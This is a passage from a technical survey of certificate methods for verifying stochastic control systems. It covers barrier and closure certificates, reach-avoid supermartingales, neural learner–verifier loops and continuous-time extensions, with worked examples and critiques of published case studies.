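With noise, a barrier can rarely rule out a piece entirely, but it can bound the probability of completing it. Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani developed the method for this case in *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018). They fix a horizon of N steps and use an ordinary finite automaton, which accepts a finite run if it ends in an accepting state. For each piece, they reuse the finite-time safety bound, with the final region as the unsafe set. If the certificate V is at most γ on the starting region and grows by at most c per step on average, the probability of completing the piece within T steps is at most γ + cT. For a path with m automaton states, T is N + 2 − m, the number of steps left if every other edge takes one step. If the middle state has no loop, T is 1.

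The bound for a piece holds from every state in its starting region, however the system got there, so the bounds along a path can be multiplied. Every violating run follows at least one path, so the probability of a violation is at most the sum of these products over all paths. If the search finds no barrier for a piece, that piece contributes a factor of 1.

A simplified version of the two vehicles shows how the calculation works. The gap between them starts at 6 metres. At each step it grows by one metre with probability 2/3 and shrinks by one metre with probability 1/3. A gap of 3 metres counts as a near miss, and a return to 6 metres counts as a recovery. The specification forbids a second near miss after a recovery. Its negation is F(near miss and F(recovery and F near miss)), and the automaton has one path to acceptance, with three pieces:

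1. The gap falls from 6 to 3. Take V(g) = 2^(3−g), which is 1/8 at the start and at least 1 at 3 metres or less. One step multiplies V by ½ with probability 2/3 and by 2 with probability 1/3, which leaves it unchanged on average. The bound is 1/8.
2. The gap recovers from 3 to 6. This is certain to happen, so the bound is 1.
3. The gap falls from 6 to 3 again, with a bound of 1/8.

The product is 1/64, which is also the true probability. Since c is zero, the result holds for all time.

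Now suppose that the specification also forbids a collision, a gap of 0. The negated automaton has four paths:

| Path of the gap, in metres | Bound | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 0 | 1/64 | 0 |
| 6, 3, 0 | 1/64 | 1/72 |
| 6, 3, 6, 0 | 1/512 | 0 |
| 6, 3, 6, 3 | 1/64 | 1/72 |
| Total | 0.049 | 0.028 |

The path "6, 0" stands for a collision without a near miss, which is impossible because the gap changes by one metre at a time. Its bound is still positive because Jagtap and colleagues bound the chance of getting from 6 to 0 by any route, whereas the method for noiseless systems restricts where the system may go in between. The sum therefore counts some collisions more than once, and an automaton with more paths can make this worse.

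Large starting regions also weaken the bound. If every gap from 1 to 3 metres counted as a near miss, the bound for the piece from near miss to collision would have to hold for a start at 1 metre. This would raise it from 1/8 to 1/2, even though the gap always enters that region at 3 metres.

### Published case studies

The same group's *Formal Synthesis of Stochastic Systems via Control Barrier Certificates* (2019) extends the method to designing a controller. At every state, some input must keep the average growth of V to at most c, and the controller picks such an input. Each automaton state has its own controller, and the system switches controllers when the automaton changes state. If several edges leave an automaton state, it isn't known in advance which one the run will take, so the method merges their target regions and searches for one barrier and one controller that cover them all.

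The main results of the two papers are as follows.

| Case study | State variables | Steps | Certified probability | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-room building | 10 | 10 | 0.982 | 0.9984 to 0.9997 (simulation) |
| Lorenz model of convection | 3 | 10 | 0.986 | 0.9912 to 0.9972 (simulation) |
| Heated room, three valve settings | 1 | 50 | 0.977 | none |
| Heated room, continuous valve | 1 | 50 | 0.928 | 0.9995 to 0.9996 (grid) |
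| Lane keeping at 10 m/s | 4 | 400 | 0.869 | 0.920 to 0.963 (simulation) |

The ten-room case shows that the method can handle ten dimensions. The computation took 18 minutes with quadratic barriers, for a linear model with no heaters. The specification is easy to satisfy, though. If all ten rooms start between 18 and 19.75 °C, they must not all be between 20.25 and 22 °C at the same later time, and vice versa. Jagtap and colleagues give the horizon as 50 steps, but their calculation allows nine steps for the piece, which corresponds to a horizon of ten. The discrepancy may arise because ten five-minute steps last 50 minutes.

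In the heated room, the temperature starts between 21 and 22 °C and must stay between 20 and 23 °C. With a continuous valve, the certificate bounds the probability of failure at about 7 per cent. A tool that divides the temperature range into 314 cells put the same controller's failure probability below 0.06 per cent. In seven minutes, the tool also designed a new controller with a failure probability below 2 × 10⁻⁷. A grid is the better choice for one variable, but the same tool could not produce a bound for the four variables of the lane-keeping model.

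The lane-keeping search took about 30 hours, but the polynomial printed as its certificate does not meet the required bounds. At the origin, which is a permitted starting state, it equals 0.059 but should be at most γ = 0.03125. At the edge of the lane, 2 metres from the centre, it is about 0.3 but should be at least 1. This may be a misprint, but for now the support for the figure of 0.869 comes from the simulation of 100,000 runs.

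None of these case studies has a neural controller. The theorem covers any fixed policy, but the 2019 paper limits its computations to dynamics that polynomial equalities and inequalities can express. *Verification of Switched Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* applies the same decomposition to continuous-time systems that switch between modes. It uses either one barrier for all modes or several barriers, and its guarantees also hold only over a finite horizon.

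### Where the decomposition fails

A barrier has to be low on one region and high on another, so the two regions must not touch. The first example in the 2018 paper breaks this rule because its three regions share edges. The point (5, −5) belongs to two of them, and the reported bound requires a function that is both at most 0.00232 and at least 1 there, which is impossible. The paper gives a probability of 0.9941 that the specification holds over five steps. But a run from (−0.01, 1), a starting point the specification permits, has a 42 per cent chance of entering a forbidden region on the next step. The 2019 version of the example uses three separate discs.

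The same difficulty arises when a piece starts and ends with the same label. For example, if the specification forbids visiting a region twice, the piece from the first visit to the second would need a barrier that is both low and high on that region.

Even when the regions are well separated, there may be no barrier that gives a useful bound. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) lists as an open problem the lack of any advance guarantee that a barrier exists.

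The most serious limitation concerns liveness. A run can violate "visit a, then b, never c" by entering c, an event whose probability a barrier can bound, or by staying in automaton state 0 or 1 forever. Both states are accepting in the negated automaton, so the run starts in an accepting state and there is no piece to cut. A barrier bounds the probability of reaching a set, so it does not bound the probability that the run stays where it is. A deadline does not help, because the run can still violate the specification by staying in state 0 until time runs out. Jagtap and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting their 2018 method to formulas built with "next" and "always". The 2019 paper admits all LTL formulas over finite runs, but for a formula such as F a the bound is trivial from any starting state outside a.

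This approach cannot verify even some persistence properties, because cutting every path forbids even a single visit to an accepting state, and a correct system may make a few. Unrolling the automaton copies its cycles so that the first visit no longer counts. Murali, Trivedi and Zamani (2023), in *Closure Certificates*, proved that only the first unrolling can help. Each further copy of a cycle consists of pieces with the same pairs of labels as before, so there is nothing new to cut.

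### Counting visits

A system satisfies its specification if every run visits the accepting states of the negated automaton only finitely often. This is a persistence, or co-Büchi, condition on the product system. Adding a counter is a simple way to prove it with a barrier.

Let n be the number of visits so far, and let a state be unsafe if n exceeds a chosen limit k. A barrier over the extended state (x, q, n) then proves that no run makes more than k visits. If the search for a barrier fails, one can raise k and try again. Murali, Trivedi and Zamani call such functions co-Büchi barrier certificates, and Ajeleye and Zamani have adapted them to stochastic control.

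With noise, the barrier becomes a nonnegative supermartingale V that is at least 1 when the number of visits n exceeds k. By Ville's inequality, the probability of more than k visits is at most the starting value of V, so the specification holds with probability at least one minus that value. This bound covers infinite runs, unlike the bounds that grow with T.

However, the bound usually stays below 1 even when the property holds with probability one. In the simplified vehicle example, the gap equals 3 metres only finitely often with probability one, because it tends to grow. It reaches 3 metres with probability 1/8, and after each visit it returns with probability 2/3, so the probability of more than k visits is (1/8)(2/3)^k. A counter with k = 0 can therefore certify at most 87.5 per cent, and one with k = 10 at most 99.8 per cent, but no fixed k can certify 100 per cent.

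### Certificates on pairs of states

Closure certificates do not require a limit to be chosen in advance. They build on the transition invariants that Podelski and Rybalchenko introduced for programs in 2004. A closure certificate is a function T of two states that is nonnegative whenever the system can get from the first to the second. It has to satisfy two conditions:

- T(x, x') ≥ 0 for every state x and every possible next state x',
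- if T(x', y) ≥ 0, then T(x, y) ≥ 0.

The first condition makes T(x, y) ≥ 0 whenever the system moves from x to y in one step. The second extends this backwards one step at a time, so by induction T(x, y) ≥ 0 for every y that the system can reach from x. T may also be nonnegative for other pairs, so it over-approximates reachability. Proving safety this way also requires a fixed ξ > 0 such that T(x0, y) ≤ −ξ for every initial state x0 and every unsafe state y.

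For persistence, T must have an upper bound M, and the safety condition gives way to a ranking condition. Let y and y' be two states in the region that the system should visit only finitely often. If T(x0, y) ≥ 0 and T(y, y') ≥ 0, then

T(x0, y') ≤ T(x0, y) − ξ.

Each new visit to the region therefore lowers T(x0, ·) by at least ξ. Since T(x0, ·) must stay nonnegative at every state the run reaches, the run can visit the region only finitely many times. To verify an LTL formula, Murali and colleagues apply this rule to the product of the system and an automaton for the negated formula, with the automaton's accepting states as the region. They also show that a closure certificate exists whenever the path-cutting method succeeds on a noiseless system.

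A closure certificate, which is a function of two states, can be much simpler than a barrier. Suppose a system starts at 1, 3 or 5, must avoid 2, 4 and 6, and jumps on its first step to 0, where it stays. A polynomial barrier must change sign between each consecutive pair of these six numbers, so its degree is at least five. The linear function T(x, y) = −y is a closure certificate because it is nonnegative at y = 0, the only state the system moves to, and negative at 2, 4 and 6.

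Murali and colleagues' first case study is less convincing evidence for this advantage. It uses an oscillator model with one state variable, which starts between 1.40 and 1.75 and must avoid the interval from 2.44 to 2.79. They found the linear closure certificate 10 − 4.094y but report that their search for a linear barrier failed. Yet x − 2.3 is a barrier by their paper's definition, because no step of the model as printed takes the state above about 2.2. Their search probably imposed a stronger condition, such as requiring the barrier never to increase.

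The heating example makes better use of the method. Two connected rooms start between 21 and 24 °C, and the specification says that a room may be between 20 and 26 °C only finitely often. Every run starts inside this range, so no proof can rule out all visits to it. Finding the closure certificate, with ξ = 0.5, took about an hour and a half.

Searching for T takes more computation than searching for a barrier because T has twice as many variables. With four state variables and polynomials of degree four, a sum-of-squares search involves 45 monomials instead of 15. For an LTL formula, T also needs a separate polynomial for each pair of automaton states.

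Like the counter, closure certificates also require a single bound on the number of visits that holds for all starting states. Since T is at most M and falls by ξ at each visit, no run can make more than M/ξ + 2 visits. Some systems satisfy the specification without such a bound. One example is x' = min(2x, 1) on the interval from 0 to 1, with the specification that the state is strictly between 0 and 1 only finitely often. Every run satisfies this, but a run that starts at 2⁻ⁿ makes n visits, so neither a counter with a fixed k nor a closure certificate can prove the property for all starting states.

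These certificates do not handle probabilities. The 2023 definition allows several possible next states, so it covers worst-case disturbances from a known set. With Gaussian noise, however, the system can usually reach any region from any state in a single step. T would then have to be nonnegative almost everywhere, and it could not rule out infinitely many visits.

The neural version has the same restriction. In *Neural Closure Certificates* (2024), Nadali, Murali and colleagues train a network to serve as T for a deterministic system whose equations are unknown but whose next state they can sample. They replace the "if, then" conditions with stronger inequalities, which makes training more stable but can exclude valid certificates. A known Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the next state can change as the current state changes, extends the guarantee from the sampled states to all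 others. *Control Closure Certificates* (2025) extends the idea from verifying systems to designing controllers.

### What an observer can infer

Every specification discussed so far concerns a single run. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Certificates Synthesis for A Class of Observational Properties in Stochastic Systems*, extend barrier certificates to properties that compare runs of a noisy system over a finite horizon. They consider an observer who knows the model but sees only an output of the system, with precision ε. The observer cannot distinguish two runs whose outputs stay within ε of each other at every step.

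One such property, detectability, requires that with probability at least p, every run the observer cannot distinguish from the real one ends within a distance λ of it. Another, opacity, protects a set of secret states. It requires that with probability at least p, at least one indistinguishable run ends outside the secret set, so the observer cannot be sure the system is in a secret state.

The running example x' = 0.5x + w illustrates both opacity and detectability. Suppose it can start at 0.5 or −0.5 and the observer sees only |x|. Every run has a mirror image with opposite signs and identical outputs, so the observer never learns which side of zero the system is on. If the states with x > 0 are secret, the system is opaque with probability one. Detectability requires the final state x to be close to zero, because the real run and its mirror image end 2|x| apart.

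Ordinary LTL cannot express these properties, so Cui and colleagues use a version of HyperLTL, which adds "for every run" and "for some run" to temporal logic. Its basic statements concern a pair of states, one from each run, and an automaton reads the pairs as both runs proceed. This reduces the problem to reachability in a larger system, where stochastic barrier certificates apply. For secrets about the current state, the formulation requires opacity only at the final step, whereas the classical definition requires it at every step.

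## Neural certificates for reaching a goal while avoiding danger, 2022 to 2026

A reach-avoid requirement calls for both a barrier certificate and a ranking supermartingale. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022), Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues merged the two into one function, the reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM), and trained a neural network to represent it.

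Fix a required probability p below 1. A RASM is a continuous function V such that, for some ε > 0,

- V(x) ≥ 0 everywhere,
- V(x) ≤ 1 on the set of initial states,
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe set,
- E[V(x') | x] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

If such a V exists, then from every initial state the system has probability at least p of reaching the target without first entering the unsafe set, with no limit on how long it takes.

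The proof freezes the process when it reaches the target or when V reaches 1/(1 − p), whichever happens first. Until then V falls by at least ε per step on average, so by the ranking argument the process freezes within 1/ε steps on average, and therefore with probability one. The frozen V is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at or below 1, so by Ville's inequality it reaches 1/(1 − p) with probability at most 1 − p. With probability at least p, then, the process reaches the target without entering the unsafe set, because V is at least 1/(1 − p) there.

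In the running example, x' = 0.5x + w, the system starts at 0.5, the unsafe set is |x| ≥ 1 and the target is |x| ≤ 0.2. The function V(x) = 4x² equals 1 at the start and 4 at the edge of the unsafe set, which corresponds to p = 0.75. Outside the target, V falls by at least 0.08 per step on average, so the system reaches the target safely with probability at least 75 per cent. V = 16x⁴ raises the bound to 93.75 per cent. V = 64x⁶ would give 98.4 per cent, but it rises on average near the edge of the target, so it is not a RASM.

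No condition applies once the system has reached the goal, which matters a great deal under Gaussian noise. An older rule uses two functions, a barrier that must hold for all time and a ranking supermartingale. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, point out that this rule works only if the system has a positive chance of staying safe forever. That chance is zero in the running example, so the older rule cannot be used there.

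Unless the unsafe set is empty, the definition excludes p = 1, where 1/(1 − p) would be infinite. If the unsafe set is empty, a RASM is a ranking supermartingale.

### The learner and the verifier

Žikelić and colleagues find V by alternating between two programs. One of them, the learner, starts with a policy network already trained by a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in the unsafe set. It then trains this network together with a second one that represents V. The training loss measures how far V violates each condition at a list of sample states, and the learner estimates the expected next value of V by averaging over a few random draws of the noise. The last layer of the V network can only output positive numbers, so V is automatically nonnegative.

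A low loss proves nothing, since it covers finitely many states and rests on estimated averages. The proof comes from the verifier. It lays a grid over the state space so that every state is within a distance τ of some grid point, adding up the differences in all coordinates. At each relevant grid point it then checks a stricter version of the last condition:

E[V(x') | x] < V(x) − τK.

The margin τK covers the states between grid points. It depends on three Lipschitz constants, L_f for the dynamics, L_π for the policy and L_V for the certificate. Moving the state by τ changes the policy's output by at most L_π τ. The next state then changes by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ, and the value of V there by at most L_V times that. The value of V at the present state changes by at most L_V τ. Adding the last two gives

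K = L_V (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1).

V and the policy are both neural networks, so the expectation has no closed formula, and the verifier bounds it from above. It splits the range of the noise into cells and applies interval arithmetic to each one. Interval arithmetic passes a range of inputs through a network layer by layer and produces a range that is certain to contain every output. The verifier multiplies the upper end of each output range by the probability of its noise cell and adds the results to get the bound. It also uses interval arithmetic, on cells of the grid, to check the conditions on the initial and unsafe states.

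If every check succeeds, V is a RASM and the loop ends. Otherwise the loop adds the states that failed to the learner's samples, the verifier refines the grid, and the learner trains both networks again. If the loop runs out of time, the result is "unknown", because the policy may be unsafe or the search may have missed a certificate.

The policy can in principle be a large network, because the verifier needs only its outputs and a bound on its Lipschitz constant. The networks in the experiments are small, with two hidden layers of 128 units. The verifier also has to evaluate the dynamics f at every grid point, and it needs a Lipschitz constant for f and the exact distribution of the noise. The guarantee therefore applies to a known model. For an unknown system, even the Lipschitz constant would have to come from data or an assumption.

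The method also assumes that the system never leaves the region the grid covers, but the published algorithm does not check this. In the paper's linear task, full throttle at the edge carries the state outside the region, so either the policy or the simulator has to prevent it. Cao and colleagues describe a fix that also requires V ≥ 1/(1 − p) outside the region, so that leaving counts as a failure.

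### Why dimension is the bottleneck

The running example shows roughly how fine the grid must be. With V = 4x², capped at 4, L_V is 8. The policy u = −0.5x has L_π = 0.5, and L_f is 1, so K = 8 × (1.5 + 1) = 20. At the edge of the target, V falls by only 0.08 on average, so τ must be below 0.08/20 = 0.004, and covering the interval from −1 to 1 takes about 250 grid points.

With the same spacing, a system with two state variables needs 62,500 points, one with four needs about 4 billion, and one with six needs more than 200 trillion. Refining the grid only where a check fails saves a lot of work, but the number of points still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

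K is also larger than necessary. The formula adds the effect of the policy to the effect of the state, but this policy's effect partly cancels the state's. The true value is 12. The overestimate is usually worse with neural networks, because computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is intractable and verifiers rely on loose upper bounds.

### Three control tasks

Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, each with two state variables: a linear system with limited inputs, an inverted pendulum, and a collision avoidance problem with two obstacles. For comparison, they trained an ordinary ranking supermartingale without regard to the unsafe set, then calculated the reach-avoid probability its values implied.

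| Task | RASM | Ranking first, safety afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 93.3% | 83.4% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% |
| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | none |

Each figure is the highest probability certified within a three-hour limit. The paper gives no run times for individual tasks, but a later reimplementation took about 90 seconds to certify 90 per cent for the linear system and 12 minutes to certify 80 per cent for the pendulum.

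Two of the tasks are rather easy. The linear system starts at most 0.05 from its target, while the unsafe set is more than one unit away. The pendulum starts in a square that contains the whole target. Only the collision task requires the system to travel far, from the left or right edge to the centre, between obstacles at the top and bottom.

A second experiment started from poor policies, which had received a fifth of the usual training. The method certified nothing on any task when these policies were held fixed. When the learner could also adjust the policy, it certified 96.7 per cent for the linear system, surprisingly more than with the well-trained policy, and 80.9 per cent for collision avoidance, but it still failed on the pendulum. The loop can therefore repair a policy, but the certificate then applies only to the repaired version. The results are less encouraging for controllers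 that cannot be changed, though some of the fixed policies may simply have been unsafe.

### Certifying the logarithm

A failure rate of 7 to 10 per cent is far too high for most safety-critical uses, and certifying a lower rate with the RASM conditions takes a lot of computation. V has to rise from 1 on the initial states to 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe set, which is an increase of 9 for p = 0.9 and 999,999 for p = 0.999999 over the same distance. The Lipschitz constant grows in proportion, so the grid has to become correspondingly finer.

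Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, avoid most of this by training the network to represent the logarithm of a RASM. The conditions become

- V(x) ≤ 0 on the initial states,
- V(x) ≥ log(1/(1 − p)) on the unsafe set,
- log E[exp(V(x')) | x] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state outside the target where V(x) < log(1/(1 − p)).

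If V satisfies them, exp(V) is a RASM, so the guarantee is the same. But for p = 0.999999, the network's output now has to rise only from 0 to 13.8.

The running example has a certificate of this kind, V(x) = 25(x² − 0.25). V is 0 at the start and 18.75 at the edge of the unsafe set. The last condition holds outside the target with ε = 0.15. The probability of failure is therefore at most exp(−18.75), which is less than one in 100 million. The corresponding RASM has to rise from 1 to about 139 million between x = 0.5 and x = 1.

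The gain depends on also doing the grid check in logarithms. The verifier tests whether log E[exp(V(x'))] is less than V(x) − τK, where K depends on the Lipschitz constant of V. Checking exp(V) directly would mean using its steepest slope everywhere, even where it is nearly flat. In an example with p = 0.9999, Badings and colleagues find that the direct check would need a grid more than 60 times finer in each dimension, or thousands of times as many points in two dimensions.

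Their other improvement is a better bound on the Lipschitz constants themselves. The usual bound multiplies the largest possible amplification of each layer. Consider a network with inputs a and b and output

relu(4a − b) + 2 relu(b − a),

where relu replaces negative numbers by zero. In the first layer, a unit change in a changes the two inner quantities by 4 and 1, a total of 5. The second layer can double a change, so the usual bound is 5 × 2 = 10. But the second layer doubles only the smaller of the two changes. Weighting each one by what happens to it later gives 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6. Using the fact that relu is the average of the identity and the absolute value brings the bound down to 4, which is the exact constant for this network.

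Badings and colleagues compared their method with their own implementation of the standard RASM loop on the same machine. They allowed 30 minutes per run and counted a setting as solved if at least eight of ten random starts succeeded. The highest p they tried was 0.999999.

| Task | State variables | Standard RASM: highest p | Time | Logarithmic: highest p | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 0.999 | 699 s | 0.999999 | 42 s |
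| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | none | – | 0.999999 | 175 s |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.8 | 721 s | 0.999999 | 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 0.8 | 252 s | 0.999999 | 137 s |
| Triple integrator | 3 | none at 0.9 or above | – | 0.999999 | 454 s |
| Planar robot | 3 | none | – | 0.9999 | 400 s |

The logarithm accounts for most of the gain at high probabilities. On the pendulum, the logarithm alone reached 0.999999, while the better Lipschitz bounds alone reached at most 0.9. The harder layout needed both to exceed 0.99.

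The method also worked with policies from four other reinforcement learning algorithms, but no single choice of settings suited every task. As before, the learner adjusts the policy during the search.

The number of state variables still limits what can be certified. In preliminary runs on a system with four state variables, the method certified a 0.9999 probability of reaching the goal while avoiding danger within 90 minutes, but only from five of ten random starts. Robots and vehicles often have a dozen or more state variables, so the method is still far from handling them.

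### Chaining certificates along a graph

Longer tasks can be split into short ones. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) represent a task as a graph without cycles. Its nodes are regions of the state space, and each edge is a reach-avoid task of getting from one region to the next while avoiding a given set. Each edge has its own policy and RASM.

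The algorithm visits the nodes in topological order. For each edge, it searches for the highest probability that the learner–verifier loop can certify, and at each node it keeps the highest product of probabilities along any path from the start. It skips the edges out of any node whose product is below the required p. At run time, the system follows the path with the highest product and switches policies whenever it enters the next region. The probabilities multiply along a path for the same reason that the barrier bounds of Jagtap and colleagues do.

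The specifications that fit this scheme are those of SPECTRL, a language that builds larger tasks from reach-avoid tasks by "then" and "or". "Visit a, then b, and avoid c until then" is one of them. In LTL it reads

(not c) U (a and ((not c) U b)).

A choice such as "go to a or to b" becomes two branches of the graph, and the algorithm picks the better one in advance. Since the graph has no cycles, it cannot express recurrence, such as "return to the charger forever". It also does not constrain what happens after the last region, so it cannot express persistence or unbounded safety. For example, "never touch the stairs" holds only until the task is complete.

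The test environment is a three-by-three grid of square rooms, with walls to avoid and random disturbances at every step. The robot must get from one corner room to the opposite one. Training a single policy and a single RASM for the whole trip failed. The compositional algorithm found a three-stage route with certified probabilities of 72.3, 61.5 and 74.5 per cent, whose product is 33 per cent. Each stage had a time limit of four hours.

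A certified success probability of one in three is of little practical use. The controller probably does better than that, since none of the plotted sample runs touched a wall. Because the bounds for each stage are multiplied together, any looseness in them compounds over a long chain. Ten stages certified at 75 per cent each give less than 6 per cent overall, while ten stages at 99.9999 per cent still give 99.999 per cent. The logarithmic certificates, which appeared a year later, would suit this scheme well.

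The 2023 paper tries to give a sharper bound for each link. Let λ = 1/(1 − p), and suppose that the expected value of V shrinks by a factor γ < 1 at each step until the system arrives. If V needs at least N steps to climb from 1 to λ, its expected value is at most γ^N by the time a failure is possible. Applying Ville's inequality from that point on bounds the failure probability by γ^N/λ instead of 1/λ.

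Žikelić and colleagues describe this as an exponential improvement in λ, but their illustration for the nine rooms relies on a V that cannot exist in that environment. It assumes γ = 0.99, steps of length at most 0.1 and a Lipschitz constant of 5, so V changes by at most 0.5 per step. For λ = 100, this makes N equal to 198 and cuts the failure bound from 1 per cent to about 0.14 per cent. V would need a distance of almost 20 to climb by 99, and the whole floor measures three by three. A larger λ requires a steeper V, so N can never exceed the number of steps between the starting region and the unsafe set. Each stage starts in a small square at the centre of a room, and a wall of that room is at most 0.4 away. N is therefore at most 4, which improves the failure bound by at most about 4 per cent of its value.

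### When part of the environment changes

If someone spills water in one of the rooms, the model is wrong there and the certificate is, strictly speaking, void. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) shows how much of the guarantee still holds without retraining and without knowing how the robot moves on a wet floor.

They use the fact that a RASM has to fall only where V is below 1/(1 − p). Let m be the lowest value of V in the affected region. If m is at least 1, lower the guaranteed probability to

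p' = min(p, 1 − 1/m).

Then V is at least 1/(1 − p') throughout the wet area, so the fourth condition no longer applies there. Everywhere else the condition still holds, because it concerns only one step and the dynamics are unchanged. In effect, entering the wet area counts as a failure in the proof. If m is below 1, none of the guarantee can be kept.

In the running example, suppose the dynamics become unknown wherever |x| ≥ 0.8. With V = 4x², the lowest value of V in that region is 2.56, so the guarantee drops from 75 to 61 per cent. With the earlier exponential certificate, V is about 17,000 at |x| = 0.8, and the guarantee is still 99.99 per cent. A steep certificate therefore gives a stronger guarantee when the dynamics near the unsafe set are unknown.

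Lutz and colleagues prove that the same certificate cannot give a higher p' if the change can be anything, because the robot might get stuck in the affected region, and V would then not fall there. For a neural certificate, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound on m, which is enough for a valid guarantee.

The experiments used the nine-room environment, with nine single tasks and seven possible locations for the change. Training a new certificate from scratch took about 15 minutes per task and gave an average guarantee of 51 per cent. Reusing the old certificate was roughly a thousand times faster and gave a better guarantee on average. The new certificates did worse because training does not reliably find a tight certificate, a general weakness of the learner–verifier loop.

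For whole trips across the floor, the algorithm recomputes each edge of the graph and then searches again for the best path. In one example, the original route passed through the wet room and its guarantee dropped to zero, but a detour still had a guarantee of 34 per cent. Averaged over all changes, the guarantee was 38 per cent with reuse, 20 per cent with retraining from scratch, and 42 per cent with retraining starting from the old certificate. Reuse did worst when the change was next to the destination, where every route has to pass near it. The guarantee was then 24 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for retraining from the old certificate.

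### Conditions that a convex solver can handle

For polynomial dynamics, one can search for a polynomial certificate by convex optimization instead of training a neural network. This requires the certificate's conditions to be convex, and those of a RASM are not, because V needs to decrease only where V ≤ 1/(1 − p). The region where the condition applies therefore depends on the unknown function V, and the average of two RASMs need not be a RASM.

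Cao and colleagues compare the RASM with several alternatives. One of them uses a bounded function h and a discount factor λ between 0 and 1, with

- h(x) ≥ p on the initial states,
- h(x) ≤ 1 on the target,
- h(x) ≤ 0 on the unsafe set,
- h(x) ≤ λ E[h(x') | x] at every other state.

Here h is a lower bound on a discounted probability of success, similar to a value function in reinforcement learning. Let T be the time at which a run reaches the target. Applying the last condition n times shows that h(x0) is at most the expected value of λ^T over the runs that reach the target safely, plus a remainder that shrinks like λ^n. Since λ^T is at most 1, the probability of success is at least h(x0). The conditions are convex for a fixed λ, so a solver can try a few values of λ close to 1.

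A RASM can be converted almost directly into this form by setting h = 1 − (1 − p)V. In the running example, V = 4x² gives h = 1 − x², which is 0.75 at the start and zero at the edge of the unsafe set. This h satisfies the last condition with λ = 0.981. In general, the conversion guarantees that condition only where h ≥ 0, which in this example is the whole safe region.

The discounted rule also does not require a region that the system never leaves. Such a region may not exist in one of Cao and colleagues' test cases, a two-variable polynomial system with strong uniform noise. The older pair of barrier and ranking function failed on this system at all three thresholds tested, while the discounted rule certified 65 per cent with a degree-16 polynomial in about 18 seconds. On a predator–prey model, it certified 90 per cent with degree-12 polynomials in about five seconds.

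The neural search found no valid certificate for either system. The comparison is somewhat unfair to neural networks, because Cao and colleagues limited them to two hidden layers of four or eight units and allowed only ten rounds of the loop. Even so, the older technique is clearly faster for small polynomial systems. Neural certificates are needed when the dynamics contain a neural policy, a sine or anything else that polynomials cannot express.

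### Continuous time

Physical systems do not move in discrete steps, and a guarantee for every tenth of a second leaves open what happens in between. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2024), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, extend the learner–verifier loop to stochastic differential equations

dX = f(X) dt + g(X) dW,

where W is Brownian motion, f is the average direction of movement and g is the strength of the noise. The expected change of V in one step gives way to its expected rate of change. With one state variable this rate is

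f(x) V'(x) + ½ g(x)² V''(x).

The second term, which is absent in systems without noise, can determine whether the state grows or tends to zero. In the paper's example, dX = 0.4X dt + σX dW, the state grows exponentially if σ = 0 but tends to zero with probability one if σ is above about 0.89. A suitable certificate needs curvature that makes the second term negative enough to outweigh the first. For σ = 1, |x|^0.1 falls on average even though the average movement is away from zero, whereas x² rises on average.

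The certificate V uses four levels, α_S < β_S < α_RA < β_RA. V is at most α_RA on the initial states and at least β_RA on the unsafe set, and it decreases in expectation between the target and the level β_RA. By the same reasoning as for a RASM, the system reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − α_RA/β_RA. In theory, V, the target and the unsafe set can change with time, which would cover a moving obstacle, but the implementation leaves time out to save a dimension.

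The verifier again divides the state space into cells and halves each failing cell along every dimension. It also has to bound the network's second derivatives, which are much harder to bound tightly than its values. The two test cases, a pendulum with a neural controller and a pair of coupled processes of the kind used in finance, each have two state variables. A round of verification took 15 seconds for the pendulum and 21 for the coupled processes, and the search needed about 3 and 11 rounds respectively.

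Neustroev and colleagues also claim that the system then stays in the target forever with probability at least 1 − α_S/β_S. Their conditions require V to keep falling inside the target until it reaches α_S, and to be at least β_S on the target's boundary. But as printed, the conditions allow V to rise again once it is below α_S. A run can therefore climb back to α_S any number of times, and each time it may go on to reach β_S and leave the target. The ratio α_S/β_S bounds only the risk of leaving on a single climb. Bounding the total risk also requires that V not rise on average below α_S, as in the persistence rule of Chakarov and colleagues.

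This gap matters in the pendulum example. The theory assumes that the noise vanishes at the equilibrium, but the pendulum's noise has constant strength, so the true probability of staying forever is zero, as in the running example. The guarantee of reaching the target safely is unaffected.

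## One certificate form for every LTL property that holds with probability one, 2024 to 2026

Reach-avoid certificates prove that a system reaches a goal once, and the 2016 rules prove either recurrence or persistence. None of them covers a requirement such as "if orders keep coming, deliveries keep happening", where it may be random whether the robot delivers infinitely often or the orders eventually stop. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) introduced a certificate that covers such combinations and applies to every LTL property that holds with probability one.

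### Why the automaton must not guess

The methods for noiseless systems use a Büchi automaton for the negated formula, and this automaton may be nondeterministic. The moves that make it accept a run may depend on the run's later states. This is not a problem without noise, because the proof covers every choice of moves along every run. With noise, the certificate's conditions average over the next state, so they cover only choices that do not depend on future random events.

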